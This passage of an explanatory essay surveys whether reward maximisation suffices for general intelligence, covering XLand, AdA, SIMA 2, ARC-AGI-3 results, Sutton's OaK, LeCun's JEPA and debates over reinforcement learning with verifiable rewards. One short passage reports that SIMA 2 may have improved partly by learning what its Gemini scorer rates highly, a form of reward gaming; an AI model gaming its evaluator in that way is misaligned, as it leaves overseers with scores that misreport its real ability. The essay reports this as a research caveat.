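
Training a whole brain on a single reward could also distort perception. Byrnes imagines a camper who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. Suppose the bad experience adjusts his whole brain to make such experiences less likely. He may become less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he may also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or to recognise a spider when he sees one. To avoid this kind of wishful thinking, a brain has to train its perception for accuracy rather than pleasant results. Byrnes says the brain's basic sensory processing does seem to learn by prediction,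 without the main reward.

These cases are good evidence against training every part of an agent directly on one reward, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself. A bird that could foresee the mating season would practise for the sake of a single distant reward, but real birds can't plan that far ahead. A camper who failed to notice spiders would eventually suffer for it, but might die before learning to look for them.

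Byrnes expected Silver and colleagues to answer that a system with several training signals is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated. The paper is consistent with this answer, since it allows an agent to break its task into parts such as predicting observations and learning a model. Sutton was more explicit in the interview with Hanson: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." This answers the objection but makes the hypothesis much less useful to an engineer, because a single reward would then specify what the agent should achieve, and someone would still have to work out what else its parts should learn from.

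### Evolution as a reward maximiser

Silver and colleagues suggest that we can see evolution as maximising a reward, reproductive success, and Sutton cites evolution as proof that a simple goal can lead to enormous complexity. Byrnes objects that their paper treats two kinds of learning as one. If the reward-maximiser is evolution, then reward was trivially enough for perception and language, because both evolved. If it is an animal learning during its own life, he thinks the claim that reward is enough is mostly false, because much of the brain learns from other signals or doesn't learn at all.

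Silver and colleagues draw part of this distinction themselves. They accept that some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. They attribute this knowledge to evolution in animals and to designers in machines. An artificial learner that started with nothing would have to acquire some of what animals inherit through evolution, as well as what they learn during their lives.

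Evolution also gives only limited support to the idea that a single reward is enough. Bacteria have reproduced on Earth for more than three billion years, and they do it extremely well without eyes, language or plans. The same "reward", reproduction, in the same rich world led to human intelligence in one lineage and nothing like it in millions of others. Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent's body counts as part of its environment, so a bacterium faces a very different problem from an ape. That is reasonable, but it means that even a world as varied as ours isn't rich for every agent in it.

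Roitblat adds that reward can select among actions but can't create them. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, however great the reward. He concludes that in AI the designers supply the actions. They do supply the most basic ones, such as a single chess move or a signal to a motor, but an agent can combine these into strategies that nobody supplied, such as AlphaZero's new openings.

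### Could anything count against it?

Roitblat's most serious objection is that the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the candidate's claim in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton came close to agreeing when he told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

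The charge that the hypothesis is true by definition is fair for intelligence as a whole, but not for particular abilities. No definition of intelligence guarantees that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles will need language or an understanding of tides. If the best pebble collectors didn't need them, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Critics also compare the hypothesis to behaviourism, the movement in psychology that tried to explain behaviour by past rewards without referring to the mind. B. F. Skinner extended it to language in 1957. Noam Chomsky objected that if someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that the person was once rewarded for saying this in response to some feature of the painting. If the person had said "crooked" or suggested lunch instead, Skinner would have assumed a different reward.

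Silver and colleagues answer that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because it lets an agent build up and use an internal state. Sutton likewise said the field studies what goes on inside the mind. This answers the complaint that behaviourists ignored the mind, but not Chomsky's complaint that they could invent a reward for anything.

Hanson gave the example of rats that had learned to press a lever for food and went on pressing it even when offered a free bowl of the same food. This would be hard to explain if their reward were simply food. Sutton replied that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include things like coming to understand the world. The philosopher Patricia Churchland made a similar adjustment in comments to TechTalks. She noted that animals risk their lives for their young, and suggested that they maximise reward for "me-and-mine". Both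 suggestions may be right, but if we can revise the reward whenever an animal surprises us, no behaviour could count as evidence against the claim that animals maximise reward.

Artificial agents make better tests because their designers know the reward. Suppose researchers build a simulated island where an agent can gather 100 pebbles an hour by hand, or catch fish and trade them with the inhabitants for 300. The researchers have made trading part of the best behaviour, so the only question is whether agents will learn to trade. If many different learning algorithms never did, even with far more practice than a person would need, that would count against the conjecture about learning. The researchers would have to fix the amount of practice in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the conjecture could always answer that the learner wasn't powerful enough or the island wasn't rich enough.

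The claim that rich environments demand many abilities needs a different test, with a goal in the real world. Waymo's cars already carry passengers more safely than comparable human drivers, although they can do little except drive. Silver and colleagues could reply that the cars are still far from the maximum reward, and that a better understanding of people would help them avoid rare mistakes at a closed freeway or a police roadblock. If the cars stopped making even these mistakes while remaining just as narrow, that would be evidence that one demanding goal in the human world doesn't require general intelligence.

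Language-model agents have far broader abilities than Waymo's cars, but they are a poor test of the hypothesis. They learn to predict human text before they receive any reward, so it is hard to tell which of their abilities the reward produced.

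## Does training in many varied worlds produce agents that can take on new goals?

AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but DeepMind had to train a new network for each. Developers can instead train a single network on a huge number of goals and worlds, rather than relying on one demanding reward. A program generates the worlds and goals, and the agent gets reward for achieving whichever goal it is given. Researchers then test it on goals they kept out of training. The idea is that an agent can't memorise the answers to millions of tasks, so it will have to learn skills that carry over between them.

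The tasks also have to be about the right difficulty. A robot that can barely hold a mug would learn nothing from trying to cook a banquet, because it would get no reward whatever it did. It would also learn little from a chore it had already mastered. The program therefore has to keep finding tasks near the limit of what the agent can do.

### XLand

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents at DeepMind in XLand, a simulated 3D playground of ramps, coloured floors and movable objects. An XLand goal combines simple conditions, such as whether a player is holding, seeing or standing near something. One goal might be "hold the purple sphere near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". If each condition counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the reward at each step is

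r = max over the options of (min over the conditions in that option)

Suppose the agent can see its opponent and is holding the purple sphere, but is far from the yellow one. The first option is worth min(1, 0) = 0 and the second is worth 1, so the reward is 1. With about 200 conditions to choose from, and three options of three conditions each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

One goal-conditioned policy handles all of them. It receives first-person visual input and plays for 900 steps, or two minutes of game time. It doesn't observe its reward during play, so it has to infer from the visual input whether it has succeeded.

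Before using a task for training, the program tests it by having the agent and a player that moves at random each attempt it ten times. It might, for example, accept the task only if the agent beats the random player by at least 2 points every time, the agent never scores more than 450, and the random player averages less than 5. These rules exclude tasks that are too hard, tasks that the agent has nearly mastered, and tasks that need no skill. The thresholds change during training. Several agents learn side by side, and when one clearly outperforms another, the program replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly alters the copy's thresholds. When Stooke and colleagues removed this filter from one version of the training, the agent's score on its weaker games fell by about 65%.

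DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that its agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent in the last of five generations played for 200 billion steps, or about 845 years at the speed of the game.

The final agent earned some reward in every test game that was possible to win, but this is a low bar because one successful step out of 900 was enough. A better measure is its average of 585 points out of a possible 900 on hand-designed games, which included hide and seek and capture the flag. When the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through a game, it did almost as well as an agent that started afresh with the new goal, although its goal had never changed mid-game during training.

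The agent found some inventive solutions. In one test, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed up it. This looks more like trial and error than planning, and the agent failed at tasks that required several ramps. It also fell into chasms it couldn't get out of, because its training worlds had none.

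Extra training helped with many of the harder games. On a selection of the hand-designed ones, the agent earned 39% of the maximum score without practice and 77% after 100 million more steps. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps earned 9%. Those steps took half an hour of computing but covered five months of game time, so in game time the agent learned much more slowly than a person learns a new game.

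The test goals were new only in how they combined familiar conditions. Hide and seek, for example, uses the condition "see the opponent", which the agent had met in many other games. Stooke and colleagues showed that an agent can handle combinations of conditions it has never practised, which is more than AlphaZero could do. They didn't test a goal that required a new kind of condition, such as keeping an object warm.

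### Learning within a few attempts

XLand agents were given their goal, and the rules of their world stayed the same. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) also varied the rules and hid some of them. In one world, for instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. An agent that needs a purple cube has to discover this by experiment.

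The team's agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. Training adjusts the network to use this memory well, for example by spending early attempts finding out which objects combine. After training, the weights stay fixed, and AdA learns a new task only by remembering what happened.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, both AdA and people improved over successive attempts, and AdA did so at least as quickly. The comparison may favor AdA, because the people complained of lag in the controls. AdA failed at a few tasks that people could do. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

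Several changes improved AdA's performance:

- The team varied the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Larger networks did better, especially when they had more attempts to learn from.
- A longer memory helped in the same way. A simpler kind of network, without the ability to look back at particular moments in its memory, barely adapted at all.
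- Agents that trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents with a pool of 200 million. The difference was greater for larger networks and on harder tasks.

The gains from size and memory roughly followed a power law, so each further improvement required multiplying one of them again. More tasks of the same kind may not help with situations that the task generator almost never produces, like the one with the tool.

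AdA's best method of choosing tasks used regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the agent's own. If a robot scores 2 in a house where it could score 9, its regret is 7. If it scores 0 in a house where nothing can be done, its regret is 0, so choosing tasks with high regret excludes impossible tasks as well as mastered ones. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the program has to estimate regret.

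In competitive games, the difficulty of a world depends on the opponent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a method called MAESTRO that chooses the world and the opponent together. In laser tag and car racing, choosing the hardest world and the hardest opponent separately could miss the pair with the highest regret.

### Goals in plain words

Users can give an agent built on a language model goals in ordinary language, without being limited to a formal vocabulary written by its designers. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of Gemini to play commercial video games using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The team trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. When a user asked the agent to find a house the colour of a ripe tomato, it worked out that this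 meant the red one.

Gemini Pro's knowledge of the world was not enough for it to do well in the training games. Without training on gameplay, it completed only 7% of the tasks. SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to the performance of experienced human players.

The team then tested the agents on two games it had left out of training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. SIMA 2's success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 completed only two. People who had never played the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a human beginner.

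That conclusion applies only to first attempts. People learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, while SIMA 2 could remember only a short stretch of play. When people failed, it was more often because they ran out of time, while the agent's failures were more often due to poor exploration. Minecraft wasn't entirely new to SIMA 2, since Gemini had learned a lot about it from the internet.

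SIMA 2 could also practise without human players. One copy of Gemini suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy of Gemini scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on these scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, it at first passed fewer than a quarter. It eventually passed all of them, with a higher average score than experienced players.

Gemini provided both the training rewards and these test scores, so some of the improvement might come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly. In a check that relied less on Gemini's judgement, a person gave the instructions, and the improved agent progressed much further through ASKA than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

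### Worlds generated by a model

People had to design ASKA and write the program behind XLand. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, generates a world from a text description and updates it as the agent moves. The SIMA Team had the agent practise finding things in realistic city scenes from Genie 3, then tested it in natural landscapes. It improved on most of the new tasks, which mainly involved finding the way to an object, such as a red mushroom. These tasks cover a much narrower range of goals than XLand does, although the scenes are far more varied. A generated world may also contain errors, and an agent that practises there could learn to rely on them.

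Genie 3 is a world model used as a training ground, but an agent can use a world model in other ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* formulates the aim of training as finding the policy π that maximises

E over e and g of [ Σ r_g(s, a) ]

The training objective is the total reward for a task in an environment, averaged over many environments and tasks. Learning a policy that maximizes it by trial and error alone may be impractical, because homes and laboratories are hard to reset. A better world model would let an agent test actions in its predictions before taking them.

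The paper describes three models a system could learn from the same experience. A policy predicts the next action given a goal, a forward model predicts the result of an action, and an inverse model infers which action led from one observation to the next. For example, a video of someone opening a fridge doesn't record the forces in their arm, but an inverse model could estimate the action, so a robot could learn from the video. Recent "world-action models" learn to predict both actions and their results.

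### Finding out an unstated goal

In XLand and SIMA 2's games, the agent is told what to do. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, introduced a test in which the agent has to work out its goal for itself. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already described a plan to test "goal acquisition", along with exploration, planning and memory.

Each of the 135 environments is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no explanation of what these do or how to win. The first level is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine several. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To make sure the games differed, the designers checked whether one short program could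 solve two of them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used it only if at least two of them finished every level. So the foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the environments doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores

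(h / a)²

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the person. Here h comes from the middle performer among the people who completed the level or, if there are two in the middle, from the one who needed more actions. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores only 1%. An agent that finished every level with 20% more actions than the person would score 69%. A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that the agent failed 31% of the levels.

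When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on a setup adapted to the company's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

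| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher September figure to the harness, the program that connects a model to the game and manages its memory and tools. The foundation had good reason to worry about harnesses, because one that researchers designed around a few known games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

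A setup that scores 100% overall clearly isn't limited to a few games, though it may still suit this kind of puzzle better than other work. The definition of an agent includes the whole system that chooses actions, so a general-purpose memory counts as part of the agent. Hints about the puzzles would be different, because people would have done some of the work of finding the goal. Even without the adapted setup, scores rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months.

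GPT-6 Astra also kept compact notes on how each game worked. According to ARC Prize posts reproduced in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it recorded the current level, the positions of moving parts and what each control did, and it surpassed human performance on 96% of levels. Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently flexible agents must contain a world model, and GPT-6 Astra wrote part of its model in these notes.

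It is less clear how the models acquired this ability. The foundation suspects that developers had trained earlier models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its previous tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour for each number in a puzzle without being told the code. To reduce this problem, the foundation made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately different from the 25 public ones. The new scores are therefore good evidence that models can work out unfamiliar goals, but they don't show how much training in varied worlds contributed. The experiments with XLand and AdA are better evidence on that question, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect.

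### A goal that is there to be found

The foundation describes its test as one of "goal-setting", but the standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what counts as winning. This is similar to the task of the robot that had to learn from its rewards that its job was now to feed the cat, and is different from choosing its own goal.

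Every game has a definite goal that some people have found, and the level ends when the player reaches it, whereas a shop manager gets no such signal of success. The game pauses while the agent thinks, and the agent can undo a move. Most games take a person only a few minutes. No customers try to trick the agent, and nobody changes their mind about what they want. Marcus expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and thinks the most important unknown is how robustly Astra can build world models.

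A system can also do well on ARC-AGI-3 without being useful for much else. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the team Tufa Labs won the foundation's contest with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. The contest used its own set of hidden games, so the score isn't directly comparable with those of the commercial models. The team knew what kind of test it was preparing for, while an agent in an open setting may face a goal that doesn't resemble a puzzle.

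## Must a general agent learn from its own experience rather than from human data?

The agents that did best on ARC-AGI-3 and in SIMA 2's games began as models trained on huge amounts of human-made data. Richard Sutton thinks this approach can't lead to general intelligence, because an agent has to learn continually from the results of its own actions. Yann LeCun also rejects language models as a foundation, but he thinks machines should learn mainly by watching and predicting, with little use of reward. The leading laboratories start with human data and then apply reinforcement learning.

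### Sutton's case against human data

One of Sutton's two main complaints about language models is that they have no goals. In a July 2026 speech reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he said that developers train these models to behave as people do. Without reward, the models cannot judge whether their own behaviour is good or check whether what they have learned is true.

The second complaint is that the models stop learning by the time people use them. "Their weights never change," Sutton said in the interview with Sequoia Capital. He defines intelligence as achieving goals by adapting one's behaviour, so a system that has no goals and never adapts isn't intelligent by his definition, however much it knows.

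The first complaint is true of pretraining but not of the agents that laboratories release, which were also rewarded during training for working programs and correct answers. The second is harder to dismiss, because although these agents can adapt by keeping notes, they usually stop receiving rewards when training ends.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a general agent must learn from its own experience, because developers will soon have used up most of the high-quality human data and such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. A machine trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get further, either machine would have had to make predictions, run experiments and correct its beliefs, as people did.

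They expect future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways:

- An agent will live in one long stream of experience, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- It will act on the world directly, for instance by running code or operating a telescope, as well as by talking to people.
- Its rewards will come from the consequences of its actions. If a person reads a cake recipe and rates it, the agent can never discover a recipe that is better than the person realises. If someone bakes the cake and says how it tasted, it can.
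- It will plan with a world model that it keeps correcting, and may find ways of thinking that don't resemble human language.

An agent that pursued only one reward would be of little use to people who want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user is unhappy with the results, the network would change the combination, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning.

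Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, about a thousand times as many, through its own trial and error with a program that checks proofs.

But a proof checker can give feedback almost immediately, while most feedback in the real world takes longer. If a fitness agent needs three months to find out whether a training plan worked, it gets four results a year from each user. A million users would provide four million results a year, which might be enough to learn what works on average, but the agent would still have only four chances a year to learn what works for one person. Its mistakes could also injure people. Robots have a similar problem because they break. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton described one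 response, a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing whose robots are meant to survive months of trial and error.

Sutton is less hostile to human data than his criticism of language models suggests. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His co-founder, Khurram Javed, said developers could do as much pretraining as they wanted, and the big disagreement was over not letting the models learn afterwards. Both are more sceptical of synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how to simulate the echoes before the drone could learn from the simulation, but it could learn from its own flights without one.

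### The OaK architecture

Sutton's proposed agent design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as "pull the handle until the drawer is open". The knowledge is what the agent expects to happen if it follows each option. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* gives a five-step cycle for building both. For a household robot, the cycle might go like this.

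1. The robot constructs a feature, which is something it can detect about its situation. One feature might be active whenever a certain drawer is open.
2. It sets itself a subtask based on the feature, which is to get the drawer open.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, by trying different ways of pulling.
4. It learns a model of the option. Pulling the handle takes about three seconds, for example, and usually ends with the drawer open and the sponge in view.
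5. It plans with the model. To clean the worktop, it can now consider "open the drawer, pick up the sponge, wipe" without thinking about its motors.

The cycle then repeats, with the new features built partly from the old ones. The robot tracks which features and options prove useful and concentrates on those. It runs all these steps in parallel while also learning to maximise its main reward.

Planning with options greatly reduces the number of possibilities. If a chore takes 1,000 motor commands and the robot can choose among 10 commands each time, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If the same chore takes five options, each chosen from 20, there are only 3.2 million. People plan this way too. Someone deciding whether to fly to another city doesn't think about each step to the airport.

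In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, finding out what each could do. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him explaining that "in no way are all possible sub-problems built in". An OaK agent would choose many of its own goals, but only as subgoals that help it earn its one reward.

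OaK also requires every part of the agent to keep learning without losing what it has already learned. When a network learns from an example, it changes each weight by an amount that depends partly on a number called the step size. Most networks use the same step size, or nearly the same procedure for setting it, for every weight. In OaK, each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. Weights that store well-established knowledge could have tiny step sizes, so a few unusual experiences would hardly alter them, while other weights could change quickly.

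Nobody has built a large OaK agent. Sutton said in the lecture that reliable continual learning is still missing, and that this was the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples. The first step of the cycle is also unsolved, since a robot could construct endless useless features, such as "the drawer is open and it is Tuesday". OaK is therefore a research plan, and can't yet serve as evidence that learning from experience leads further than learning from human data.

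Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to pursue this kind of research. They had been working at Keen Technologies, the startup of the programmer John Carmack. Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The company aims to build a model with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed conceded to Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

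### LeCun's alternative

LeCun has long argued that reward carries too little information to teach a machine most of what it needs to know. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning without labels or rewards was the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

LeCun mainly favours self-supervised learning, in which a system hides part of its data and learns to predict it. Language model pretraining works this way too, but he wants machines to learn mostly from video and other sensory data. A robot that watches a mug slide off a table gets at most one reward, while the video contains millions of numbers it can use to learn how mugs fall.

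Predicting every pixel would be wasteful, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns each image into a shorter summary and predicts the next summary, so it can leave out details that are unpredictable. The agent then plans with this world model. Starting from the current summary s₀, it searches for the actions a₀, a₁ and so on that make

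cost(s₁) + cost(s₂) + cost(s₃) + …

as low as possible, where each summary sₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction from sₜ and aₜ. If someone wants the table laid, the cost could measure how far each predicted scene is from a photograph of a laid table. A new photograph gives the agent a new goal straight away, with no new rewards to learn from.

Meta tested part of this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a system that learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given pictures of the desired result, it could plan how to pick up objects and put them down in laboratories that were not in its training data. These were short tasks with a visible goal. A picture can't specify a goal such as keeping customers happy, so someone would have to find another way to measure how close the system is to achieving it.

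LeCun's agent still has a form of reward. His 2022 paper gives it a fixed cost that acts like pain or hunger, and a learned predictor of future costs, which is a value function with the sign reversed. Unlike a standard reinforcement learning agent, it would use reinforcement learning only as a last resort, to correct its world model or predicted costs when a plan turns out badly.

LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that works on alternatives to language models, according to The Tech. Sutton counts it among the companies that focus on learning from experience, but at the same conference in July he criticised the fashion for world models that amount to low-level physics simulators. He said a model should be able to answer questions such as whether I will be happy if I take this job, as 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. LeCun would probably agree that a model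 needs abstractions as well as physics, since his JEPA architecture is designed to discard unnecessary detail. They disagree more about where the abstractions should come from. In Sutton's OaK architecture, they come from subtasks the agent sets itself, while in LeCun's design they come mainly from learning to predict.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The leading laboratories have adopted a third approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After pretraining, they give a model problems whose answers a program can check, and reward it for correct answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts this with the older practice of rewarding a chatbot for pleasing human readers, whose preferences are subjective.

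Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and the model writes out four attempts. Three end in wrong answers and one ends in 408, which is correct. The rewards are therefore 0, 0, 0 and 1. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each reward r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights so that every word of the correct attempt becomes more likely and every word of the others less likely. If the correct attempt multiplied 17 by 20 and 17 by 4 and added the results, the model would become more likely to split up numbers this way, without anyone having to show it the method.

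If all four attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how effective this training can be. It applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing the model any worked solutions. The only rewards were for correct answers and for following a set format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to check its own work and try alternative approaches. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the model's first-try success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition,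 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made a more usable version, R1, by alternating between training on examples and reinforcement learning. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it combined the best of the model's answers with other material. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this produced about 800,000 training examples. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless. The extra stages made the model far easier to use but only slightly better at the mathematics test, where Nature Asia gives R1's score as 79.8%.

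Pretraining exposed R1-Zero to a great deal of human mathematics before reinforcement learning began. Its training is sometimes called "pure" reinforcement learning, but that is true only of the second stage.

### New ability, or better use of an old one?

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that it learned new ways of reasoning. It could also mean that the pretrained model already knew them but seldom used them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

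1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. A pretrained model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that the trained model does far better on the first attempt, but the pretrained one solves more problems after many attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was behind on the first attempt but about nine percentage points ahead after 128. The pretrained models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models solved. But a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions could solve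 problems that its starting model could not.

A model could pass this test through lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. A pretrained model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school-level problems that it had solved less than 5% of the time. Guessing is much less likely to succeed in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

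They left open whether much more training would change the result. The ProRL study soon reported that it did, mainly on puzzles the starting model was bad at. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) then ran a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language that the model could not have seen in pretraining, for puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts.

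Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned a reward of 0. Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed. After about 100 training steps, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about another 450 steps. Then it suddenly learned the strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%, including on puzzles it had not trained on.

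This is a new ability by the standard of Yue and colleagues, but it is narrow. In similar experiments with simulated bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but did badly on problems that required a different kind of insight. *Composition-RL* (2026) also tested combinations, and reports that models trained on pairs of problems, where solving the second required the answer to the first, got better at chains of three as well.

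Cai and colleagues expanded the range of problems that models could solve by combining reinforcement learning with a small number of solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it the stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. The result doesn't show that reward can create abilities by itself, since the new ideas may have come from the stronger model.

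### The dispute in late 2026

Three papers from October and November 2026 still disagree. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. He divided each improvement into three parts: finishing an answer within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points, and most of it may have been luck. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, only about five of the successes (3.5%) held up. When length limits were tight, most of the change came from finishing the answer within them.

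Liu (2026) proved in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that when each of a model's strategies is the only way to solve some problems, any training that raises its first-attempt score also lowers its chance of solving at least one problem. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and geometry half the time. Seven problems out of ten can be solved only with algebra, and three only with geometry. If each method always works on its own problems, the model scores 50% on its first attempt. If training makes it use algebra 80% of the time, its score rises to 62%, but its chance of solving each geometry problem falls from 50% to 20%.

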